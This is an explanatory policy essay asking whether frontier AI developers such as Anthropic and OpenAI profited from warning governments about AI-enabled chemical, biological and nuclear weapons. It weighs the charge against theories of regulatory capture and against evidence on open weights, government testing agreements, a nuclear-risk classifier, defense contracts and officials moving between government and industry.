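# Did AI Companies Gain from Presenting AI as a Weapons Threat? Regulatory Capture, Incumbent Advantage and National Security

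## The weapons warning and the charge against it

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Since 2023 they have warned governments that such models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Critics say the warning has benefited the developers by bringing them close to security agencies, helping them win defense work and giving them arguments for rules that hurt competitors, above all those that publish open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run and modify the model, and nobody can withdraw it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their leading models on their own servers and sell access.

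### How the warning began

A subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. At the first, in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman proposed that the government license powerful models. At the second, on 25 July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei warned in detail about AI as a weapons threat.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when they would arise. Privacy, copyright, bias and misinformation were present problems, and systems that escape human control were a later one. He asked the senators to focus mainly on the risks two to three years away, when people might misuse AI in cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry "and especially biology". Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether a model could supply the expertise that some steps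 in making a biological weapon require and that no textbook or search engine provides. The models of mid-2023 could fill in some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from the pace of progress, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of them in two to three years, unless developers built in safeguards.

That was a conditional forecast for the period from July 2025 to July 2026. Outsiders could not check it from the testimony, because Amodei described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail". He offered senators a fuller briefing in private and reported that government officials who had already received one found the results disquieting. There are decent reasons not to publish a list of the steps in bioweapons production that a chatbot can help with, but withholding the details left Anthropic's staff and the people Anthropic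 chose to brief best placed to judge the claim.

Amodei asked the United States to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on company servers. He also wanted new and more powerful models to be required to pass safety tests before release, with priority given to national security risks, and he asked the government to fund research on testing, which was in its infancy. He conceded that strict tests might slow AI development substantially and said that this might be necessary. He also said in his testimony that bad actors might "repurpose open-source models" if powerful enough ones became available, a statement that critics have since emphasized.

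TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) reported that the warning alarmed both Democrats and Republicans. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed licensing for high-risk AI development among the standards on which he saw a bipartisan consensus forming. But the ranking Republican, Josh Hawley, had raised a different concern in his opening remarks, before Amodei spoke: who would end up with the power. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, Hawley asks the room to imagine AI under the control of "one or two or three corporations that are basically governments under themselves".

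The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* traces the piecemeal policy response. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for dangerous models, requires stronger controls when a model crosses set thresholds for biological or chemical capability. By 2026 the warnings focused more on hacking. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and gave it only to selected companies and organizations responsible for critical software. In June 2026 an executive order created a voluntary 30-day process for developers to show new models to the government before release.

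### The charge at full strength

Different critics argue different parts of the case. Together, they claim that AI companies gained in four ways, and each claim depends on a chain of cause and effect.

The first is access to officials. A company that tells them about a weapons danger, and holds most of the evidence for it, becomes the expert they must consult. Briefings lead to joint testing, and then to a standing relationship that smaller firms and universities do not have. A critic would say this process began with Amodei's private briefings in 2023.

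Defense contracts are another possible gain, since a model dangerous enough to worry the security services is one they might want to use for the same reason. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei reported a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, awarded that July, and the use of Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks. The order of events is consistent with the critics' account, but also with the department simply buying good software.

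The third gain is an argument against open weights. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and cut off those who misuse it. The publisher of an open model can do neither. That difference hardly matters if the danger is a plagiarized essay, but if the danger is a manufactured epidemic, a release that nobody can reverse starts to look reckless. Open models are also cheaper. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) points out that every business that adopts one is one customer fewer for Claude or ChatGPT.

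Finally, rules can burden smaller rivals more than large companies. Audits, risk assessments and pre-release tests cost roughly the same whatever a company's revenue, so a startup may not be able to afford what a giant can. The developers' proposals of late 2026 for slowing frontier AI development revived this complaint. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the presidential adviser David Sacks as saying, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb".

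A critic's best argument may be that weapons misuse is the only harm on Amodei's 2023 list for which keeping the model on the company's own servers counts as a remedy. Strict rules on copyright or privacy would have cost Anthropic money. Amodei did tell the senators that the proposed tests could cover those subjects too, but he asked them to focus on other harms.

### Motive, gain and harm

None of this requires anyone to have lied. Suppose a plumber believes a boiler is leaking carbon monoxide, warns the landlord, and is paid to replace it. Whether the tenants benefit depends on whether the boiler really leaked and what the new one cost, not on whether the plumber was sincere.

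The argument over AI companies conflates the same three questions: what the companies believed, what they gained, and whether the public lost. Amodei has separated the first two. In July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he acknowledged that a ban on open models would shield American developers such as Anthropic from competition, and added that this "has never been my goal". He was admitting that Anthropic would gain from a ban, but his own word is weak evidence that gain was not his motive.

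Critics also shift between the questions. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called Amodei "deluded" in October 2026. Seven weeks later, LeCun accused Amodei of hyping dangers to "stay in control". If Amodei is deluded, he believes his warnings, but he could hype dangers without believing in them. LeCun might think both accusations are partly true, but they call for different evidence, and evidence for the first counts somewhat against the second.

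The dispute over companies' motives tends to draw attention away from whether regulation harms the public. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, compares AI regulation to food-safety rules. These rules probably favor restaurant chains, which can spread the cost of compliance over many branches and afford lobbyists. San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and few diners would prefer to have no rules, so the public is better off even though the chains gain an advantage. Whether AI is comparable is debatable, since it requires billions of dollars of chips and a restaurant does not. But the example shows that evidence of companies gaining from regulation does not prove that the public was harmed.

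### Weapons framing and race framing

A second confusion is over which fear the companies are supposed to have profited from. Weapons framing presents AI mainly as something that could help people commit mass murder. It supports controls such as tests before release, limits on who can obtain a model, and caution about publishing weights. Race framing presents AI mainly as a contest with China. It usually supports fewer domestic controls, because each test takes time while China continues to develop AI. Kahn reports that Sacks made this argument in August 2026, writing that a federal AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China".

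Anthropic appeals to both safety and the race with other countries. In his 2023 testimony, Amodei asked for safety tests and for a secure supply chain so that the United States could "maintain its lead". He connected the two by arguing that a country well ahead of its rivals has room to impose strict standards on its own companies. The 2025 statement emphasizes the race more. It presents American chips in Chinese data centers as the real danger to American leadership and notes that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control.

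The bioweapons warning and the argument about racing China both support keeping advanced chips from China, but they fit together less well on other questions. The Cairo Review's essay argues that Anthropic's public case too often merges the need for strong safety governance with the need for a decisive American advantage, which gives Beijing reason to see any safety standard as a tool of exclusion. Combining the two arguments also complicates the charge of profiteering, because a defense contract won by a company that makes both cannot simply be attributed to its bioweapons warnings. OpenAI, Google and others could also use the race argument, as could firms that never said much about pathogens.

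### Who makes the charge, and who rejects it

The accusation comes from at least three camps, which want different things.

Opponents of regulation make the charge most loudly. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology. On 14 October 2025, he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning an effort to bend regulation to its own benefit, and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). When Anthropic and OpenAI sought relief from antitrust law in September 2026 so that they could slow down together, Sacks replied that they wanted the law suspended so they could "form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI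 to slow down*). He did not object to the companies slowing down on their own, with product liability as a check on them.

Advocates of open models make up the second camp. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. LeCun has made the charge more harshly. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 he told a senator worried by an Anthropic report on an AI-powered cyberattack that the senator was "being played by people who want regulatory capture". On 22 November 2026, replying to a clip of Amodei's 2023 testimony, LeCun wrote that Amodei had been hyping dangers "since GPT-2" to make open models illegal.

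OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, a text generator, gives LeCun some support. In February 2019, when Amodei was vice-president of research there, OpenAI at first released only a reduced version. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) that the full model's output was barely more credible in a Cornell test than that of the smaller version already public, scoring 6.91 out of 10 against 6.72. But OpenAI's stated fear in 2019 was mass-produced fake news, not weapons. Much of what critics have said since is not about weapons either. Ng was talking about extinction, LeCun in 2025 about hacking, and Sacks about state laws. Their charge is against frightening talk in general, and the CBRN warning is only one instance of that.

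The third camp distrusts corporate power and wants more regulation, but not regulation written by the companies. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six Senate hearings and found that the 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and that their stories about AI framed how senators discussed governing it. Leach quotes Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. Kak and her colleagues wrote in a 2023 article that nearly every AI startup and research lab depends on the computing infrastructure of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. On that view, the industry was concentrated before any safety rule existed, which is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim that regulation causes the concentration. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, similarly argued on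 16 September 2026 that President Trump was foolish to think that AI needs no regulation, and that the public should not leave the job to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic rejects the accusation. Its co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In his statement of 21 October 2025, a week after that attack, Amodei cited SB 53, a California law on frontier models that Anthropic had supported. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers. In a post on X in August 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the frontier companies and favor smaller ones trying to catch up. He also argued that AI concentrates power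 for reasons unrelated to regulation, chiefly the cost of computing. Kak and her colleagues, who are on the other side of the argument, made much the same point about computing in 2023.

The exemption answers the complaint about startups well, at least for that law. It answers the complaint about open weights less well, because large companies can also release their models' weights. Kahn, a Fortune editor who has no commercial stake in an AI model, also sided with Amodei on 18 August 2026, but only in rejecting the idea that any regulation must end in capture.

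Frontier developers are divided on open weights. Axios reported that in July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. OpenAI and Google abstained at first and then signed. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign. As of that summer, the claim that "the AI companies" used weapons fears to shut out open models therefore applied mostly to Anthropic.

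## How regulatory capture works and how it can be recognized

Sacks and LeCun have accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", a term that has acquired several meanings over about half a century. In the oldest sense, an industry obtains rules that protect it from competition. Later scholars extended the term to industries that persuade governments not to regulate them, and to officials who unknowingly adopt an industry's worldview. Each kind of capture requires different evidence, and a company could be guilty of one without the others.

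### Why an industry might want rules

The classic account of regulatory capture is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler began with the one power that governments have and companies don't, the power to coerce. A government can make people pay taxes and forbid them to trade. An industry with enough political influence will try to use that power for its own profit, and Stigler listed four things it might ask for: cash, barriers against new competitors, measures that hold back substitutes for its product or promote goods that people buy alongside it, and prices fixed by the government. As an example of the third, he wrote that butter producers would like to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

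A cash subsidy has the drawback of attracting new firms that want a share of it, which a barrier to entry does not. Stigler therefore expected any industry with enough political influence to try to control who may compete with it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let anyone launch a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

The public loses more from such arrangements than the industry gains, so Stigler also had to explain why voters put up with them. He argued that following politics takes time and effort. An import rule may be worth millions to a refinery, which will hire people to track it, while each driver loses only a few dollars a year, too little to justify the effort of finding out why.

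Stigler's oil example resembles the dispute over AI because the policy's defenders appealed to national security. The United States limited oil imports on the ground that it needed a domestic supply in wartime. Stigler put the cost to Americans at $5 billion a year or more. He did not try to find out whether anyone in the oil business sincerely worried about war, though he suspected that oilmen would laugh at the idea. He pointed out instead that a tariff would have been a cheaper way to protect domestic supply, because the profits from keeping foreign oil out would have gone to the Treasury and not to the refiners. This suggests a test that does not require knowing anyone's motives. If another measure would have met the danger equally well and paid the industry less, the danger does not explain the government's choice.

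The charges against AI companies fit Stigler's list fairly well. A licensing or testing requirement could keep newcomers out. Open-weight models are a substitute for the companies' products, as margarine is for butter in Stigler's example. Defense contracts bring in money, although payment for a service is not a subsidy. Sacks's complaint about a "cartel" is roughly a complaint about price-fixing.

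Stigler also noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than they have in the market. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Favors for small firms are therefore normal in regulation that an industry has obtained for itself. The revenue exemption in California's SB 53 is a good answer to the complaint that the law crushes startups, but it is much weaker evidence that the large developers did not shape the law to suit themselves in other ways.

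Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that in the early 1930s states allowed heavier trucks where railroad journeys were longer and trucks competed less with trains, and he took this as a sign of the railroads' influence. But thinly populated states have long railroad journeys, and heavy trucks also endanger fewer people there, so legislators who cared only about safety might have written the same limits. Carrigan and Coglianese make this point in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, following the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. They add the broader criticism that Stigler assumed, but never established, that private and public interests conflict. They also note that within about a decade the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which industries acquire regulation and keep it.

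Sam Peltzman, who turned Stigler's theory into a formal model, later proposed a softer version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule can do good on balance and still favor large firms. For example, American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large companies can bear the expense far more easily than small ones.

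### Raising rivals' costs

A rule can help an established firm without keeping competitors out of the market. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how in a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*. Suppose a new rule adds $1 per unit to a large firm's costs and $3 per unit to those of its smaller competitors. If this forces the competitors to raise their prices by $3, the large firm can do the same and make $2 more on every unit it still sells. It may also gain some of their customers. A firm generally profits from such a rule when the rule raises the price it can charge by more than it raises the firm's own costs.

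Salop and Scheffman contrasted raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive a competitor out and hopes to recover the money afterward. Predatory pricing fails if the competitor survives. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately and does not require any competitor to leave the market.

On Salop and Scheffman's account, a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule burdens its competitors more, and the fixed cost of an audit weighs least on the largest firms. The common defense that the AI companies would have to pass the same tests they propose for everyone else therefore proves little. The theory needs some adjustment for open weights, because nobody can raise the price of a model that its publisher gives away. A restriction on publishing would help Anthropic by removing a cheap alternative that limits what it can charge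 for Claude.

### Sincere advocates and interested firms

In Stigler's account, industries seem to lobby alone. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how they can have allies with moral motives. Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons. Bootleggers supported the same bans because they sold alcohol illegally and had no legal competition on Sundays. The two groups never had to meet. A legislator could vote for the ban, give the Baptists' reasons in public and please both groups. Yandle thought that rules with both moral and commercial backing were more likely to pass and to last.

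The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It does not call the advocates insincere, and it allows that firms in such coalitions may share their concerns. But it argues that either way, the result is rules whose costs fall hardest on small firms and newcomers. It gives two reasons developers might want such rules: they may expect harsher ones if they stay out of the debate, and competition threatens their profits. According to R Street, quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and the technical lead has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with another ten close behind.

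Those figures do give the incumbents a motive to shut out competitors, but they also suggest that any attempt to do so had made little progress.

The larger weakness in R Street's argument is that a coalition of interests does not show a rule to be bad, just as the restaurant chains' advantage does not discredit food-safety rules. R Street says that safety legislation creates openings for capture "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks". That is true, but whether to accept the danger of capture depends heavily on how large the risks are. A test that costs startups some money is well worth it if it prevents an epidemic, but not if the weapons threat is imaginary. R Street discusses job losses at some length but never discusses weapons. It concludes that private arrangements such as insurance and voluntary standards may govern AI better than the state, but it needs much more argument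 to support this for a harm that could kill people who never bought the product.

Dickinson (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from history in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that new technologies, from the printing press to the elevator, have provoked wonder, then fear, then laws that entrench incumbents, and that it would be better for courts to apply the existing law of fraud, contract and injury. That may well be right for most of what AI does, but it fits weapons poorly because courts mostly award damages after the harm, and no defendant could pay for an epidemic. The same objection applies to product liability, which Sacks prefers.

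Some people worry about capture without wanting less regulation. Thomas Metcalf argues for caution in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025). He holds that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, describes the harms and injustices that captured safety rules could cause, and criticizes several proposals for preventing them. He defines capture as powerful organizations using regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. Under this definition, an accuser has to show that an organization profited from regulation and explain why that profit was unjust.

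### Influence over what officials know

Besides seeking a particular rule, an industry can influence what officials believe before anyone drafts one. This is easier in AI than in most fields because the companies hold so much of the evidence. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods into types. A company sets the agenda when it steers officials toward some problems and away from others. It manages information when it releases convenient facts and withholds inconvenient ones. It can also overload officials with more material than they can assess. Cultural capture is subtler and happens when officials come to defer to an industry because they admire its executives or move in the same circles.

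Amodei's 2023 testimony could illustrate both agenda-setting and information management, since he steered senators toward misuse and kept the detailed findings for private briefings. But an honest biosecurity expert with no financial stake might have done the same. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and even desirable, particularly when it gives regulators technical knowledge. Reiss (2012), a legal scholar, had already urged people to stop name-calling and treat it as an empirical question when closeness between regulators and industry serves the public and when it undermines it.

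When US agencies propose rules or request information, anyone may send written comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 substantial comments from 40 such federal proceedings on AI and extracted the sources that each one cited. After allowing for length, the study found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law. It found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture, in which companies gain influence by overwhelming officials with technical material.

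The word "alone" is important in that finding. Written comments are the public part of lobbying, so a company is unlikely to use them to tell the government something sensitive. Private briefings of the kind Amodei offered the senators leave nothing for researchers to count.

### Threats to survival and the problem of secrecy

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe an especially strong form of agenda-setting that they call securitization. Someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as the state or the population. The speaker then cites that danger to ask for measures that ordinary politics would not allow, perhaps secrecy, emergency powers or decisions by a small circle. However alarming the claim, the issue moves out of normal debate only if the audience accepts it.

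Buzan and his co-authors set aside whether the danger is real, because a government can securitize a real plague as easily as an invented one. They generally preferred that issues stay in ordinary politics, where opponents can object and officials have to give reasons.

Amodei's warning about biological weapons looks like an opening move of this kind, though he mostly asked for less dramatic measures, such as tests before release, which drug makers already go through and a legislature can debate in public. Limits on who may publish a model's weights and standing arrangements between a few companies and the security agencies come closer to exceptional measures. Framing AI as a race can also securitize it, but if a Chinese lead threatens the nation's survival, the exceptional measure is to excuse American companies from rules that would otherwise apply.

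Secrecy makes capture harder to detect. An outside researcher would compare the policy with the danger and then look at who influenced the choice. But outsiders cannot judge whether a policy is proportionate when an agency classifies the evidence of danger, and they cannot tell whether a company helped write the criteria for testing models when the criteria are secret. Evidence of industry influence is scarce even when nothing is classified. Wei and colleagues relied on anonymous interviews because most information about it is not public.

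There are often good reasons for the secrecy, so the lack of public evidence should change an observer's view very little. It does not clear the companies, and a critic who treats it as a sign of concealment has a theory that nothing could refute.

### What studies of AI policy have found

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, asking which methods of influence mattered most. None of the interviewees then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviews are best read as a record of that period, when no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on such systems.

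| Method of influence | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Academic capture, such as funding research | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Status of executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

These counts reflect what experts thought important and do not measure how well any method worked. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy at that point.

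Most of the experts interviewed feared that companies would obtain weak regulation or none. They described lobbyists using race framing, telling policymakers that rules would make America lose an "AI arms race" with China. Only three interviews covered companies using policy against competitors, which is the charge that Sacks and LeCun make. One of these experts thought developers had no reason yet to seek protection from rivals because their products were not yet profitable. That reason no longer applied by 2026, when businesses were choosing between paid access to Claude and cheaper open models. Another said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs billions. This is a fair point about firms that want to build a frontier model from scratch, but it is less convincing about firms that adapt an open model, because someone else has paid for the training run.

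Some interviewees described how support for regulation could be self-serving. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, which would cost them little and force competitors to catch up. Others named Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rulebook, as a voluntary scheme that could set the agenda for legislation. Several also worried about private auditors, who can depend on the companies they assess. That dependence casts doubt on R Street's hope that private governance would escape capture.

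Wei and colleagues also questioned the sincerity of companies and executives who allege capture when the allegation serves their own interests. Their examples include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and LeCun, who then worked for Meta, a leading publisher of open models.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring research, and searched for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had been sharing among themselves, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the international AI summits of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The team found 249 instances of these mechanisms, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

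That total is uncertain. Two people read each article independently, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles. For 35 articles, their choices did not overlap at all. They settled the differences by discussion and dropped cases on which they could not agree. This is a legitimate method, but another team might well arrive at a different total. The list of mechanisms is also very broad. It includes disregard for existing copyright and privacy law, which most people would call lawbreaking rather than regulatory capture. Birhane and colleagues state that their study is descriptive and does not show a causal effect on regulation, but their conclusion goes further, as they want policymakers to treat the industry's influence as an emergency.

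Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments that accompanied these mechanisms, finding them in 49 articles. The most common, in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Appeals to the national interest, including talk of an AI race, came third, followed by competitiveness in 12 articles and inconsistent rules in seven. All of these are arguments against regulation. Birhane and colleagues describe no recurring argument that AI is dangerous and therefore needs stricter control.

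This is some evidence that fear of weapons is not the industry's usual means of influence, and it agrees with what Wei's interviewees said two years earlier. But neither study was designed to test the claim about weapons. Birhane's readers were noting arguments that companies and governments used to excuse capture, and they might not have counted a call for safety testing as one. The usual pattern is also weak evidence about Anthropic, which has asked for rules more often than most of its competitors.

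### What would count as proof

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) sets the most demanding standard. It defines capture as an industry repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and toward its own, through its own intent and action. Someone who alleges capture must therefore provide a model of what the public interest required, show that policy shifted away from that and toward what the industry wanted, and give evidence that the industry intended the shift and acted to cause it.

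It is hard to define the public interest, to show that policy shifted away from it, and to show that a company intended that shift. Wei and colleagues asked their experts what AI regulation should be for and got 14 different goals, so any model of the public interest will be open to dispute. A shift in policy has to be judged against what would otherwise have happened, which nobody observes. Carpenter has warned that a rule matching one group's wishes is not enough to establish capture, since officials may have wanted the same thing for their own reasons. A company that lobbies for a rule it believes to be good intends to change policy, but not to move it away from the public interest. Its sincerity therefore matters to intent, which is only one part of the case. ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, has also noted that there is no accepted measure of capture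 and that too few qualified people could apply one without bias.

Capture also comes in degrees. In the same volume, Moss and Carpenter call it strong when the resulting regulation harms the public on balance, and weak when regulation still does good but less than it could. They think perhaps all regulatory systems are weakly captured, and suspect that strong capture is far less common. Food-safety rules that favor restaurant chains would be weak capture at worst. Sacks's charge against Anthropic supports having no rules only if the capture is strong.

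For the claim that AI companies profited from weapons warnings, the standard can be broken down into six questions:

1. What did the company ask for, and did any government do it? A proposal that nobody adopted may be evidence of intent, but it cannot be capture.
2. How serious is the weapons danger in the judgment of people who gain nothing from it? Without some answer, there is no public interest to compare the policy with.
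3. Could another measure have dealt with the danger as well and benefited the company less? This is Stigler's argument about the tariff.
4. Did the company's warnings about weapons change the policy? Officials may have had their own fears, or wanted to beat China, or simply liked the product.
5. Did the company gain relative to its competitors, after subtracting what the policy cost it?
6. Was the public worse off than it would have been with no rule, or only worse off than with a better one?

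## Access to security agencies

The first gain that critics allege is access to officials. They argue that security agencies cannot judge a weapons warning themselves, so they rely on the company that gave it. In their view, this reliance gives the company standing with the agencies and a say in how to measure the danger.

### Who can judge a weapons warning

AI developers do much of the testing for weapons risk themselves. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes the biological tests. Evaluators ask a model short questions about biological weapons and set it longer tasks that imitate stages of making one, sometimes using a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one. They also record how easily a user can get around the safeguards. The developers bring in outside evaluators such as Deloitte Consulting and work with the British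 government's AI institute, but a contractor still depends on the company that hired it.

The US government has far less capacity to test AI than the British government. Its main testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write that CAISI has the deepest AI expertise in the government and that most other agencies "sorely lack" such expertise. They worry that a developer could find dangerous biological capabilities in an unreleased model and not be required to tell the government.

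The agencies depend on the companies, and this is the best-documented part of the critics' account. But that dependence would exist without weapons warnings. The companies know most about the models because they built them, and CAISI is small because the government chose to spend little on it. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. A company that wanted to remain the only expert on its models would have little reason to do that, although it might prefer a friendly testing center to a stricter regulator.

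OpenAI has also tried to change the rules on testing AI models for weapons risks. Under US export controls, sharing certain information about pathogens with a foreign colleague counts as an export, even if both people work in the same San Francisco office. A license can take a month or more, but companies often want to finish their tests within weeks. On 27 October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general authorizations to test for CBRN risks without individual licenses. This is lobbying over how a company may measure its own models' dangers, but Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom are former State Department lawyers, recommend something similar, with audits and limits on which foreigners could take part. Because independent specialists want much the same change, the request is hard to call an attempt at capture.

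### The nuclear partnership

Government scientists know far more about nuclear weapons than anyone at an AI company, and much of what they know is secret, so a company cannot write a good test on its own.

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began assessing Anthropic's Claude for nuclear risks. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the NNSA and the department's laboratories to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and worrying ones. Anthropic reported 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests and had already begun running the classifier on Claude's traffic. It planned to share the approach with competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

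Anthropic gained a working relationship with a nuclear weapons agency, which it could mention to customers and senators. But it probably gained little say over how to measure nuclear risk, because the agency knew which questions mattered and the company mostly did not. Sharing the method with competitors also doesn't look like an attempt to keep an advantage. Outsiders can't properly check the 96 percent figure, because a full list of what the classifier should catch would be sensitive.

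### Testing agreements

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had by then renegotiated the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

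Under the May agreements, the government can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions are valuable because testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of anthrax if it refuses every question on the subject. Only the developer can provide such a version of a closed model.

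In return, the companies get regular contact with the people who design the government's tests. CAISI had been renamed by October 2026, and NIST's page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Its staff help industry develop voluntary standards and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They also represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The administration is open about these roles, but an office that both examines developers' products and argues their case to foreign governments is easier to influence than one that only examines the products.

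The published terms do not show whether any company has used this contact to soften a test. The center's reports might have helped outsiders find out, by letting them compare its findings with the companies' own. But the center stopped publishing reports on how safely certain systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why.

### Former officials and former employees

People have moved between the government and AI developers in both directions. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency (NSA), joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Anthropic announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council in August 2025. Its members included the former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, the former acting defense secretary Patrick Shanahan, the former deputy CIA director David Cohen, and two former heads of the National Nuclear Security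 Administration, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby. Anthropic wanted their advice on government uses of AI, and former officials like these also have contacts in government.

The AI Safety Institute reached its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, who left in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI until 2021, became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities, was once a special adviser to the British prime minister (Willison 2026, *They screwed us*). In June 2026, Graham was reportedly among the Anthropic staff meeting Commerce officials about the export order that had taken two of the company's models offline.

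Critics can reasonably argue that an official who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it, but none of these moves shows that this happened. Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned by working for a developer, so a government that refused to hire them would have even less expertise.

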